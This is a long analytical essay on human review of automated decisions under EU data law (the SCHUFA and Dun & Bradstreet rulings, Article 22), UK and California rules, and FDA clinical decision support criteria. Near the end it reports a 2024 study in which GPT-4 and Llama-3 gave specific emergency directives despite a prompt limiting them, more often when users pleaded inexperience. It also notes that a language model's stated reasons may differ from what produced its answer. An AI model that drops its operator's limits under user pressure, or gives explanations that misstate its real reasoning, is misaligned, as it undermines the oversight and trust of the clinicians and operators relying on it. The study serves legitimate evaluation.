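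| An officer weighs the score against other evidence and departs from it when the evidence points the other way | Probably not | No |

As the row on combined factors shows, a credit bureau may take its own scoring outside the GDPR's limits by persuading lenders to feed more variables into their software, but the lenders still need an exception or a person involved in the decision.

Boardman and Lölfing, of the law firm Bird & Bird, think others have exaggerated the judgment's reach. The Hamburg data protection authority said it could apply to AI-based decision systems in general. Boardman and Lölfing reply that it concerns scores that carry heavy weight and does not cover a score that is one non-decisive factor. They also question the Court's premise, because credit bureaus typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone.

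Whether Article 22 applies does depend on how much weight the lender gives the score. A bureau that sells an identical score to 500 lenders could be inside Article 22 for some of them and outside it for others. The argument about contracts is less convincing. A clause shows what the bureau asked for, but if the lender still refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers, the clause has had little effect.

The ruling also doesn't apply to every vendor. SCHUFA chose what data to hold and how to score people, so it was a controller, the party responsible for the processing under the GDPR. The vendor of a hiring tool often processes applicants' data only on the employer's behalf, and the Article 22 duty then stays with the employer. A vendor that kept its own database of candidates and sold scores to many employers would look much more like SCHUFA.

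### The explanation that a person can demand

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the person can demand an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. A complex formula or a description of every computational step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome.

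A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. The company can't simply refuse to disclose the information, as SCHUFA did with OQ.

To explain in March why someone failed a check in October, a vendor must have stored the inputs and model version from October and built a way to rerun the model with one input changed. The explanation might be "with one missed payment instead of three, you would have passed". A loan officer still reviewing the application could also use that sentence, since it shows which fact to check.

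In September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers to applicants who asked about automated rejections of their credit card applications, according to the data protection blog datenschutz-notizen. But the GDPR guarantees an explanation only for decisions within Article 22. A lender with enough human involvement has no such duty, so an applicant whose file got a barely sufficient human review may learn less than one who was rejected automatically.

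### Finding out whether a person took part

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that specialists in its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had.

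The two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same review process. Besides proof that an employee handled the case, a company in Uber's position therefore needs training records, written authority for the employee to overrule the system, and notes showing what the employee looked at. A click log doesn't include any of these records, and few products store all three together.

In a 2025 case, the Austrian data protection authority examined the rejection of a consumer who had applied online for a contract with the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it about a minute later based on a score from the credit bureau KSV1870. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had taken part in the rejection, according to datenschutz-notizen.

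The speed of the rejection suggested that no one had reviewed the application, but a supplier could easily remove that clue. If Unsere Wasserkraft had held every rejection for two days, the consumer might have assumed that someone had read the application. Tracing the workflow step by step, as the authority did, would still have shown that there was no reviewer. This method would work less well against a company that had put a person in the workflow only to press a button.

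The authority allowed the supplier's automated decision because it accepted that the decision was necessary for entering into the contract. No exception applied to KSV1870, which had no contract with the consumer. No law authorised its decision either, and the consumer had not explicitly consented. The authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and passing on the consumer's score for automated decisions without consent. It also found that both companies had breached their duties to inform people.

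The same rejection therefore involved a decision by the customer that was lawful in principle and one by the vendor that was not. The order covers one person's data, but its reasoning would apply to most bureaus, since they rarely have a contract with the people they score. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a vendor can count as the decision-maker without being able to use the contract exception, which is the easiest one for decision-makers to use. Bureaus therefore have a strong reason to make sure their scores don't determine the outcome.

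The privacy organisation noyb, which initiated the KSV1870 complaints, also coordinated access requests by 2,440 people to another bureau, CRIF. Noyb found over 28,000 transmitted scores in the records, according to datenschutz-notizen. If a bureau had to obtain valid consent from each person before supplying scores for automated decisions, its business would change a great deal.

### Showing that a score is only one factor

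A bureau that wants to stay outside Article 22 should start by sending lenders a probability with a margin of error and the main reasons behind it, so that they have information to weigh. A red "decline" label, or a default cut-off that the lender never changes, suggests that the bureau has already decided. The bureau also needs to know how lenders use the score, which it can't see from its own servers. Its contracts would have to require lenders to report how many applicants they accept in each score band and allow the bureau to check those reports.

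The lender should have evidence besides the score and use it. Its written credit policy should list the other factors and explain when they can outweigh the score. For each case, the product should record the documents the officer opened, the factor that decided the outcome, and the officer's authority to approve an applicant with a low score. Under WP251, the impact assessment should also record the stage at which the officer becomes involved.

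A lender could produce most of this evidence without any officer really weighing the case. If the form has a compulsory field called "other factors considered", a busy officer may pick "income" from the menu 60 times a day, and the lender's records would be complete even though the review was only a formality.

Outcomes are harder to fake, but they need careful interpretation. Suppose the lender refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants who score below 600 and 150 of 1,000 who score above it. That gap doesn't by itself show that the score decides the result, because low scorers may also have lower incomes and larger debts, and a careful officer would refuse many of them anyway. It is more informative to compare applicants with similar incomes and debts who score just above and just below 600. If the lender accepts 80% of those at 605 and 4% of those at 595, the ten-point difference in score is deciding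 the result. Acceptance rates of 72% at 605 and 65% at 595 would support the claim that the score is one factor among several.

SCHUFA doesn't prescribe this or any other method. The comparison would be easy for a large lender, which already holds the data, but a small one might have too few applicants near the cutoff, perhaps only a dozen a year. The comparison also doesn't measure whether officers made good decisions when they departed from the score, so an officer who approved people at random would pass.

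### How the UK and California define involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 in UK law with four new articles. The new test requires "meaningful" human involvement. The Act doesn't define the term, but anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This is consistent with SCHUFA, because heavy reliance on a profile counts against finding the involvement meaningful. Ministers can also make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

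The reform gives British companies less reason to pay for a nominal reviewer and somewhat more reason to automate openly. For most personal data, the UK now allows significant automated decisions as long as the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Adding a person to each decision frees a British lender only from those safeguards, whereas it also frees an EU lender from a prohibition. The stricter limits still apply in the UK to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

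California's rules are much more specific. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and employment. Businesses must comply from January 2027. The rules don't apply if a business's human decision-maker knows how to interpret the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

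A developer could turn California's definition of human involvement into a product specification fairly directly, by training reviewers to interpret the score, showing them the rest of the file and letting them overrule the result. The definition is close to WP251, but it is part of binding regulations and explicitly requires that reviewers can interpret the output. A reviewer who doesn't know whether 71.4 is a good score doesn't meet it, however senior they are. Neither the California regulations nor WP251 mentions review time.

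California's definition also depends less on how heavily the decision-maker relies on the score. An earlier draft covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the agency dropped that part in 2025. A loan officer might understand the score, read it with the applicant's bank statements, have full authority over the decision, and still refuse 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. The California rules would probably treat this as human involvement, whereas in the EU the bureau that supplied the score might have made an automated decision.

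SCHUFA's approach covers officers who look careful but always defer to the score, whom a checklist of competence and authority may miss. It may also cover good officers who follow a score because it is accurate. California's approach is easier for an honest business to plan around, but a dishonest one could satisfy much of it with paperwork.

### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus on data rules. The rewrite would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of cases in which an organisation may make them. The Council of the EU (2026) restored the right in a draft of May 2026.

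The wording may matter little in practice, since the Court of Justice already treats the right as a prohibition with exceptions. Opening the contract exception to decisions a person could have taken would matter more. The preamble of the Council of the EU's June draft adds that a company with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. This comparison covers only automated systems, so the company wouldn't have to consider whether having a person decide would be less intrusive.

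Neither draft defines "solely", so neither would make it clearer to employers and lenders how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. The change also would not help KSV1870, because it had no contract with the consumer.

The EU's data protection regulators want the proposed change clarified so that it is meaningful and legally sound, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, calls on lawmakers to reject the whole package. In the European Parliament, a joint committee draft published in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

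The Parliament has not yet adopted a position for its negotiations with the Council. A split inside the EPP, the Parliament's largest political group, led it to pause its internal talks, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a page by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The existing rules stay fully in force until the two institutions agree on a text, as the law firm NautaDutilh stresses in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A vendor planning a product for 2027 should therefore build for Article 22 as the courts now read it.

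### Would a good monitor protect people better?

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that good monitoring under Article 14 of the AI Act may protect people better than the human involvement in each decision that Article 22 of the GDPR seems to require.

The argument rests on a distinction between two causal roles. A human is "in the loop", like a gate, if the process can't produce a decision without them. A human is "on the loop", like a switch, if the process produces decisions by default and they can prevent or change them. A rule that a recruiter must approve each rejection puts the recruiter in the loop, even if they approve everything. If rejections go out after 24 hours unless the recruiter objects, the recruiter is on the loop.

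Baum and Laux treat human oversight as part of the test for whether Article 22 applies, and they require more than a person's place in the process. An overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system consciously, and to intervene where needed, so as to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" all day without judgement is a necessary part of the process but does not oversee the system. Baum and Laux argue that, under Article 22's wording, the only test is whether a person was present.

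They may be right in cases like the hiring tool. Suppose 24 of the 400 applicants hold foreign qualifications that the parser can't read. A recruiter who approves files one by one has to notice the same fault in up to 24 files, perhaps hours apart. A monitor who compares the ranks of applicants with foreign and domestic degrees could notice it once, stop the tool, and have all 24 scored again.

But the comparison is uneven, because it sets well-run monitoring against rubber-stamping. Monitoring with a dashboard that nobody opens protects people no better than a rubber stamp does. Rubber-stamping already doesn't count as human involvement under WP251 or the Amsterdam court's ruling, so a fairer comparison is with an officer who reads each file properly. That officer can catch an error that affects one person. If the tool misread a single scanned page and turned ten years of experience into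 one, the dashboard averages wouldn't change enough for the person monitoring them to notice.

Baum and Laux also note that a reviewer who checks weekly logs can improve future decisions but not one that has already taken effect. If the rejection emails have gone out, the monitor's discovery helps the next round of applicants, but the 24 stay rejected unless the employer reopens their cases. Baum and Laux treat a batch check before the outputs take effect as a form of real-time oversight with a delay. Holding the rejections for a day would let the monitor protect these applicants too, with very little downside.

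Baum and Laux acknowledge that monitoring is also harder than it looks. They draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that automation leaves people with a more demanding task and less practice at it. A monitor has to stay alert to a process they aren't shaping. In a small company, the monitor may also be the recruiter who approves the shortlist, and so be checking a process they help to run. Baum and Laux suggest giving the review of overall patterns to someone independent, or having the product show where the recruiter's judgement differs from an outside benchmark, but they don't think either measure removes the conflict.

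Their claim therefore seems right for faults that repeat across many cases, if someone can still stop the results from taking effect. It is much weaker for an unusual individual case. Applicants would do best with both monitoring for repeated faults and a person who reopens individual cases on request. Article 22 already provides for that person, along with the right to an explanation, when an employer automates openly under the contract exception. An employer that keeps a barely sufficient reviewer in every decision does not have to offer applicants either the second review or the explanation.

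This is probably the best argument for making the contract exception easier to use. But it depends on somebody building the monitoring, which neither the exception nor the proposed amendment requires.

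## What must software show a clinician to avoid US medical-device regulation?

Software that recommends treatments to doctors can avoid US medical-device regulation if, among other conditions, it lets them check the reasons for each recommendation. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then doesn't examine the product before hospitals use it, and the clinician's review replaces the agency's. If the clinician doesn't review a recommendation, it may reach the patient without being checked by anyone outside the company.

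### The four criteria

The exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act applies to each function of a product separately, and a function must meet all four criteria.

Criterion 1 rules out software that acquires, processes or analyses medical images, signals from lab-test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing. Criterion 2 requires the software to work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. A program may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan, and a single blood-glucose result but not a continuous monitor's stream of readings. Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease, so software that advises patients directly does not meet it.

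Under Criterion 4, the vendor must intend the software to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, and must not intend the professional to rely primarily on them. Because the test is about the vendor's intention, software doesn't become a device just because a doctor accepts 200 recommendations in a row without reading the reasons.

The health secretary can also bring an excluded function back under the device rules after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This requires a comment period followed by a final order.

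### What the vendor should disclose

In its guidance of 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that a vendor first state the software's purpose, the professionals it is for and the patients it covers. The vendor should then identify the medical information the software needs and explain how to obtain it, why it matters and how good the data must be.

The vendor should also explain in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The explanation should cover the general approach, the data behind it, and the results of clinical studies, in enough detail for doctors to judge whether the data represent their own patients. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected data.

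A vendor can describe the software's purpose, inputs and method in either the software or its labelling. Only the patient-specific information belongs in the output. Much of the disclosure could therefore be in a PDF that the hospital's IT department files at installation, like the manual that an EU vendor writes for employers.

Two of the FDA's examples show that disclosure alone can determine whether software is regulated as a device. Both tools search a database of clinical studies and give the doctor a ranked list of approved treatments, one for cancer and one for depression. The cancer tool meets Criterion 4 because it provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The depression tool does none of this, so the FDA treats it as a device, although its ranking might be just as good.

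In another example, a vendor trained an algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Despite the large dataset, the software is still regulated as a device because doctors can't see which information it took from the patient's record, how the cases were distributed, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

These recommendations don't bind vendors, who may enable independent review in any other way that satisfies the statute. They don't bind the FDA either, so following all of them is good evidence of compliance but doesn't guarantee it.

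The FDA adds that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether their design meets Criterion 4, but it doesn't specify the cases or the test. A vendor could just ask ten doctors whether the explanation was clear. That would reveal far less than a test with planted errors, which the EU's oversight standard may end up requiring.

### A screen for a patient with kidney failure

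One FDA example is a tool that lists treatment options for end-stage renal disease, the point at which the kidneys no longer work well enough to sustain life. The tool compares the patient's record with published practice guidelines. The table shows what its screen might look like for an imaginary 67-year-old patient.

| Part of the screen | What the kidney specialist sees | What the specialist can check |
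|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "For kidney specialists treating adults with end-stage renal disease. Not for urgent decisions." | Whether the tool suits this patient |
| Inputs | Diagnosis, age, and blood results from 3 March, each linked to its place in the record | Whether the results are recent and correct |
| Method | The name and date of the guideline, the studies behind it, and the vendor's test results | Whether the guideline is current and the tests covered similar patients |
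| Options | Transplant assessment, haemodialysis, peritoneal dialysis and care without dialysis, each with the guideline criteria that the patient meets | Whether each option really follows from the guideline |
| Missing data | "No surgical history found in the record" | What to ask before choosing |

The warning about missing data could change the treatment. Peritoneal dialysis uses the lining of the abdomen as a filter, and scar tissue from earlier surgery can make it difficult. The warning prompts the specialist to ask whether the patient has had a bowel operation at another hospital. The recruiter had no similar warning that the tool couldn't parse a foreign qualification.

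The prompt appears only for data the vendor listed as an input, though. If surgical history isn't listed, the software won't flag its absence, and the clinician has to think of it unaided. A specialist probably would, but a general doctor covering the clinic might not, which is one reason to state whom the tool is for.

This is an easy case for Criterion 4 because the software applies published rules. The specialist could produce the same list from the guideline and the record in an hour. The tool saves most of that time, and the specialist can still check any line that looks odd.

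### Urgent decisions and hurried ones

In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet Criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, however well it explains the basis for its output. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, because it reasons that automation bias grows in urgent situations, when people can't properly weigh other information.

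The FDA supports its claim that urgency increases automation bias with a single source, a 2004 aeronautics conference paper. That is weak support, especially now that clinical experiments on automation bias exist. The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, calls the claim controversial because physicians make urgent decisions all the time. But the exclusion of urgent software doesn't depend much on the claim, because a doctor with 30 seconds to decide can't read a guideline.

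It is harder to tell which decisions count as urgent. The FDA regulates software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours, but not software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. A vendor whose tool predicts events over the next two weeks can't tell from these examples whether the FDA would regulate it.

The time limit also doesn't depend on the clinician's workload. The kidney tool isn't time-critical because the choice of dialysis may be weeks away, but the specialist may have only a 15-minute appointment in which to choose. Checking four options against the guideline at five minutes each would take 20 minutes. In its example, the FDA expects the specialist to have sufficient time and training. Criterion 4 doesn't require the hospital to provide either, whereas the EU AI Act at least requires deployers to train and support the people who oversee high-risk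 systems.

*FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), an opinion piece on the physicians' site KevinMD, argues that busy doctors are unlikely to click through layers of explanation when an output looks reasonable and their employer rewards speed. It offers no data, but the incentive it describes is real.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA published drafts of its guidance in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. It replaced that version on 6 January 2026 without first inviting public comment, then reissued the text on 29 January with a minor correction. Marty Makary, then commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

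The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance treated time pressure and automation bias mainly under Criterion 3. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that the FDA read four conditions into that criterion, including that the software must not support time-critical decisions. Regulatory attorney Brad Thompson objected that Congress had never enacted such a condition, according to BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. The 2026 version moves the discussion of time pressure and automation bias to Criterion 4.

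Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on a food and drug law blog, conclude that the move changes nothing in practice, because urgent software was already a device. Slides from the FDA's 2022 webinar, *Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, already listed the same limit under Criterion 4. But the move does put the rule on firmer legal ground. The statute never mentions urgency, but it does require that a professional be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations, which takes time.

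The treatment of single recommendations changed more. Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a list of options, and a risk score for a specific disease counted as a diagnostic output that failed Criterion 3. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a tool that recommends a single antibiotic and another that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk.

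Such software is still legally a device because it fails Criterion 3. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA could withdraw its leniency. The law firm Covington adds that the FDA hasn't defined when a single option is "clinically appropriate".

One flaw of the old rule was that a vendor might have to pad a list with drugs that no sensible doctor would prescribe. But a doctor who sees three plausible antibiotics has to choose between them. A single recommendation can be accepted with a click, so the reasons shown on the screen become more important for prompting a review.

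The FDA also made its disclosure requests less demanding. In 2022, it asked vendors for a summary of their software's logic or methods. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies, thought the 2022 requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet", partly because vendors had to explain their software without revealing trade secrets. The FDA now asks for a summary of the general approach, which could include the logic or methods, at a level of detail that suits the user. It also wants vendors to put the most relevant information first to avoid information overload.

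This may well improve review, because a doctor is more likely to read half a page than 40 pages. But the vendor chooses what goes on that half page, and a company whose tool did poorly on patients over 80 might present its average accuracy first and leave the breakdown by age two clicks away. The FDA still recommends describing results in enough detail for doctors to spot such a weakness, so a vendor that hid it completely would struggle to defend the design.

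### Showing reasons or seeking clearance

A vendor can choose whether to avoid device regulation through disclosure only if its software could meet the other criteria. Software that reads scans fails Criterion 1, and software that warns of sepsis deals with a condition too urgent to qualify, so both fall under FDA regulation whatever their makers disclose. The company behind the mammogram follow-up tool could either disclose enough to avoid regulation or disclose less and accept it.

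To qualify for the exemption, that company would have to reveal its inputs, describe its 100,000 cases properly, and show which variables drove each recommendation, which would tell competitors something about its method. A vendor that relies on guidelines or studies must keep its sources up to date and may have to pay publishers to give doctors full study reports. Some vendors will also have to pay for usability tests. But software that meets the criteria faces much lower barriers to market entry and a lighter compliance burden, according to the National Law Review.

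If the company seeks clearance instead, it has to produce evidence for the FDA, wait for a decision and meet continuing duties after the product goes on sale. Once cleared, the product can include features that the exemption rules out, such as image analysis or urgent alerts. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) counted more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices with FDA authorisation by July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024.

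For most software that can qualify, disclosure probably costs less than regulation as a medical device. Vendors therefore have a good reason to build explanations, but also a reason to remove an urgent alert or an image feature that might have helped patients. A product that presents its reasons well can also reach hospitals without the FDA assessing its accuracy. Gonzalez and Newberger are broadly sympathetic to lighter rules, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

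The developer has to make the first judgement about whether its product is regulated as a medical device, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* acknowledges can be difficult. Past enforcement may not help much. The warning letter that Gonzalez and Newberger discuss went to WHOOP, which sells a wearable that estimates blood pressure, and it concerned the separate exemption for wellness products. In January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance in a way that, in their view, leaves the letter with little force. Vendors that depend on the FDA's leniency towards single recommendations run the risk that the agency could reverse that position just as quickly.

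### Can a language model show its basis?

Many medical chatbots search a library of documents and then have a language model write an answer with citations. Such a chatbot might recommend haemodialysis for the 67-year-old patient, give three fluent reasons and cite a guideline. The specialist can check whether the guideline supports the recommendation, but can't tell from the text whether the three reasons affected the answer.

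*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI misdiagnosis, argues that language models fail the requirement of independent review. A model produces its answer through calculations that nobody can read as a chain of reasoning, and the explanation it then writes is another output, not a record of those calculations. A citation may be invented, or it may be real but not support the claim, which a clinician will discover only by reading the source. Checking eight citations at two minutes each would take 16 minutes, longer than the appointment.

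Whether this argument succeeds depends on what "basis" means, which the exclusion doesn't define. It could mean the evidence that supports a recommendation, or the process by which the software arrived at it. These are the same for the guideline tool, because the rule it displays is the rule that produced the list, but they can differ for a language model.

The first reading better fits the purpose of Criterion 4, because Congress wanted clinicians not to rely primarily on the software. A specialist who reads the guideline, compares it with the record and reaches the same conclusion as the chatbot is relying on professional judgement, even if the chatbot reached it in a different way. People check their colleagues' conclusions in much the same way, though the reasons colleagues give aren't always the ones that persuaded them.

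But some of the FDA's guidance suggests that clinicians need to see how the software reached its recommendation. The FDA recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, and the mammogram tool failed partly because doctors couldn't see the variables that had influenced the recommendation. However, the FDA accepts a general summary of the approach and lists AI techniques among the possible approaches, so it can't be requiring a full trace of every calculation.

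Showing the evidence alone seems sufficient when the recommendation follows from it. But the more the model adds beyond that evidence, the less a clinician can learn by checking it. Suppose the guideline supports both haemodialysis and peritoneal dialysis for this patient, and the chatbot ranks haemodialysis first "because of the patient's age". The real cause may be that haemodialysis appears more often in the model's training text. The specialist would then weigh the patient's age carefully and never examine the actual reason for the ranking.

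A vendor can narrow this gap by limiting the language model to finding facts in the record and using fixed rules to match them to the guideline. The specialist could then inspect the rules, although the model might still misread the record. The vendor could also link each citation to the exact passage, which would cut two minutes of checking to perhaps 20 seconds. If the model gives age as a reason, the vendor could test this by running the case several times with different ages. If haemodialysis still comes first for a patient of 40, age probably wasn't the reason. This test resembles the "what if" explanation that the EU's Court of Justice suggested for credit checks, and it would give the specialist much better information than the model's own explanation.

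### Chatbots that give device-like advice

General-purpose chatbots raise a more basic problem, because users can ask them anything. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether a prompt could keep May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3 within the exemption. They based the prompt on the FDA's criteria, telling each model to support a health professional's judgement and not to give specific directives, especially in emergencies.

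The researchers then asked the models for advice in five medical settings, repeating each set of questions five times. None of the final answers about preventive care gave device-like advice, meaning a specific diagnosis or treatment. In emergencies such as cardiac arrest, sepsis and opioid overdose, all of GPT-4's responses and 52% of Llama-3's did. When the user pleaded that they were "just an intern" and didn't know what to do, the figures were 80% and 36%.

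These models are old, and current ones may follow such instructions much better. The experiment also tested for directives and urgency, not whether the models gave a basis that a clinician could review. But it does show that writing the legal limits into a prompt was not enough at the time. Llama-3 sometimes displayed device-like advice on preventive care and then replaced it with a refusal, so a doctor reading quickly could have seen the advice before it disappeared.

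Refusal can also do harm, because some of the advice that broke the rules was to give naloxone for an opioid overdose or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction, which bystanders can do and which saves lives. The researchers judged all of the models' suggestions clinically appropriate, but in their own table Llama-3 advises aspirin for both emergencies, and aspirin treats neither. A regulator would want people to get the naloxone and adrenaline advice but not the aspirin advice, and the distinction between device and non-device advice doesn't separate them.

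Whether a chatbot is legally a device depends on its intended use, not on whether it gives device-like advice. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that clinicians increasingly use general models for clinical decisions, and that the models would probably count as devices if companies marketed them for this. The same answer can therefore fall inside or outside the FDA's rules depending on how the company markets the chatbot. Criterion 3 rules out the exemption for products aimed at patients. Martin and Peile (2026) argue that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, is already an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms.

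### What the FDA hasn't settled about AI

The FDA's 2026 guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, in a list of approaches that also includes expert panels and statistical modelling. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't explain how AI products can meet the criteria, or how it will treat chatbots for clinicians and AI-written referral letters. The guidance also doesn't address how a model's explanation can differ from the process that actually produced its output.

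In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency stresses on its page for the paper that the document is not guidance and changes no policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, and formal policy could be months or years away. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper has drawn more than 500 comments with competing advice.

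The paper contains a different answer to the problem of opaque software, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes as an evaluation modelled on how physicians qualify. A product would first undergo benchmark tests, somewhat like board exams. It would then have to perform well in realistic clinical conditions, which could be tested, for instance, by having clinicians judge its answers to real cases. Once it was on sale, clinicians might periodically review samples of its outputs.

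For language models, this looks more promising than written reasons. If clinicians judged 1,000 of the chatbot's dialysis recommendations and found 30 wrong, mostly in patients with earlier abdominal surgery, the specialist would learn how far to trust the tool and when to be careful, without having to reconstruct how it reached each answer. But the proposal covers only products the FDA regulates as devices, so a vendor that believes its chatbot's fluent reasons satisfy Criterion 4 could sell it to hospitals without putting it through any of the tests.

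## Which review features have vendors built because of these rules?

A chatbot may cite a dialysis guideline because its vendor wants to satisfy Criterion 4, because doctors wouldn't buy the product without citations, or because the vendor's lawyers worried about unsupported answers. The screen looks the same in each case, so the citations alone don't reveal the reason. Better evidence that a law produced a feature would be a legal text listing what the screen must contain, a release date soon after the law, or the feature's removal once the law is repealed.

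### Features with older origins

If a vendor adds a second-reviewer step to its lending software and calls it "Article 14 oversight", the name is weak evidence that Article 14 of the EU AI Act led to the feature. Banks asked for a second signature on large loans, and factories fitted machines with stop buttons, long before anyone drafted the article.

Other features come from a legal requirement that Congress created to inform loan applicants rather than to help loan officers. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons. A lender's software therefore needs to produce reasons such as "too many missed payments", which a loan officer can also use to question a refusal.

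The US federal certification programme for health-record software includes audit logs in its privacy and security criteria, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. The legal purpose of these logs is security, but a hospital could also use them to check whether a doctor opened a patient's record before accepting an AI recommendation.

Even the display of sources may not be a response to Criterion 4. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology society, lists what the certification programme required for clinical decision support before its 2024 update: a bibliographic citation, the developer, the funding source and the release date. If a record system showed a doctor the study behind an alert in 2023, its vendor could have been following that rule, Criterion 4, or both.

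### Tools for building hiring models

Hiring software gives some idea of whether the AI Act changed products before its high-risk rules applied. For the doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) audited eight "AutoML" tools, which build a predictive model from a table of past data with little expert work. An HR department could give one of these tools ten years of hiring records and get its own applicant-ranking model. The department might then have both a provider's and a deployer's duties under the AI Act, and would need the review features in the tool or in something it built around the tool.

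Four of the audited tools (Dataiku, DataRobot, RapidMiner and a product from H2O) have a graphical interface. The others (AutoGluon, FLAML, PyCaret and H2O's Python version) are code libraries. Narayanan used the tools as a business user without data-science training might, looking for bias, trying to correct it and preparing a compliance report. A second part of the audit ran the tools on hiring data and measured how the resulting models treated different groups.

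Most of the tools didn't let users override fairness decisions or adjust fairness settings in a meaningful way. Few could monitor bias after deployment, and the tools often kept no record of users' fairness-related actions. Few displayed alerts or explanations, and most explanations gave a final metric but not the cause of the problem. Very few tools had a dashboard that compared demographic groups, and users of the code libraries often had to write their own or add another library.

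"Override" has a narrower meaning here than in Article 14. It refers to the model's builder changing how the model treats men and women overall. A recruiter who wants to move one applicant up from 212th place needs a different control on a different screen. The audit is therefore better evidence of whether an employer could find a fault in its model than of whether a recruiter could correct a single result.

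The audit may also understate what vendors sell. Narayanan chose the graphical tools partly because they had free or research versions. If a vendor reserves its approval steps and audit trail for paying customers, an audit of the free version would miss them. The thesis lists Dataiku, DataRobot, IBM and Google among the companies adding bias detection, explanation modules and audit trails.

Narayanan attributes those additions to the "regulatory and ethical demands" of HR buyers, which combines two causes that are hard to separate. For example, an employer's legal team might read the AI Act and add a question about audit trails to its next tender. The vendor then builds an audit trail to win the contract and later says, truthfully, that a customer asked for it. The law prompted the request, but the vendor only had to satisfy whoever wrote the tender. If the tender asks "Does the product log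 user actions?", a vendor whose product records only logins can answer yes.

### What people in the industry report

Interviews suggest that many buyers don't ask for much proof of compliance. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK for *Trust and Transparency in AI*, all from companies that already used AI in core business processes. Ten of them described having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance. A vendor may be able to satisfy such a customer with a certificate or a confident answer, without changing its review screen.

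Five of the 15 reported confusion about what the AI Act would mean in practice, and 11 pointed to a lack of AI-specific standards. It is hard to design a feature to comply with a rule without knowing what the rule requires. Thirteen said that companies were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks, which suggests that these companies often put speed ahead of oversight.

These interviews are only indirect evidence about design decisions. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks, and the sample included one product designer but no machine-learning engineers or user researchers. Someone in customer support can describe how a company handles compliance without knowing why the "override" button requires a reason. The design team's own records could show why, for example in a 2025 ticket that reads "add reason field, needed for Article 14".

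### An approval queue in Medicare

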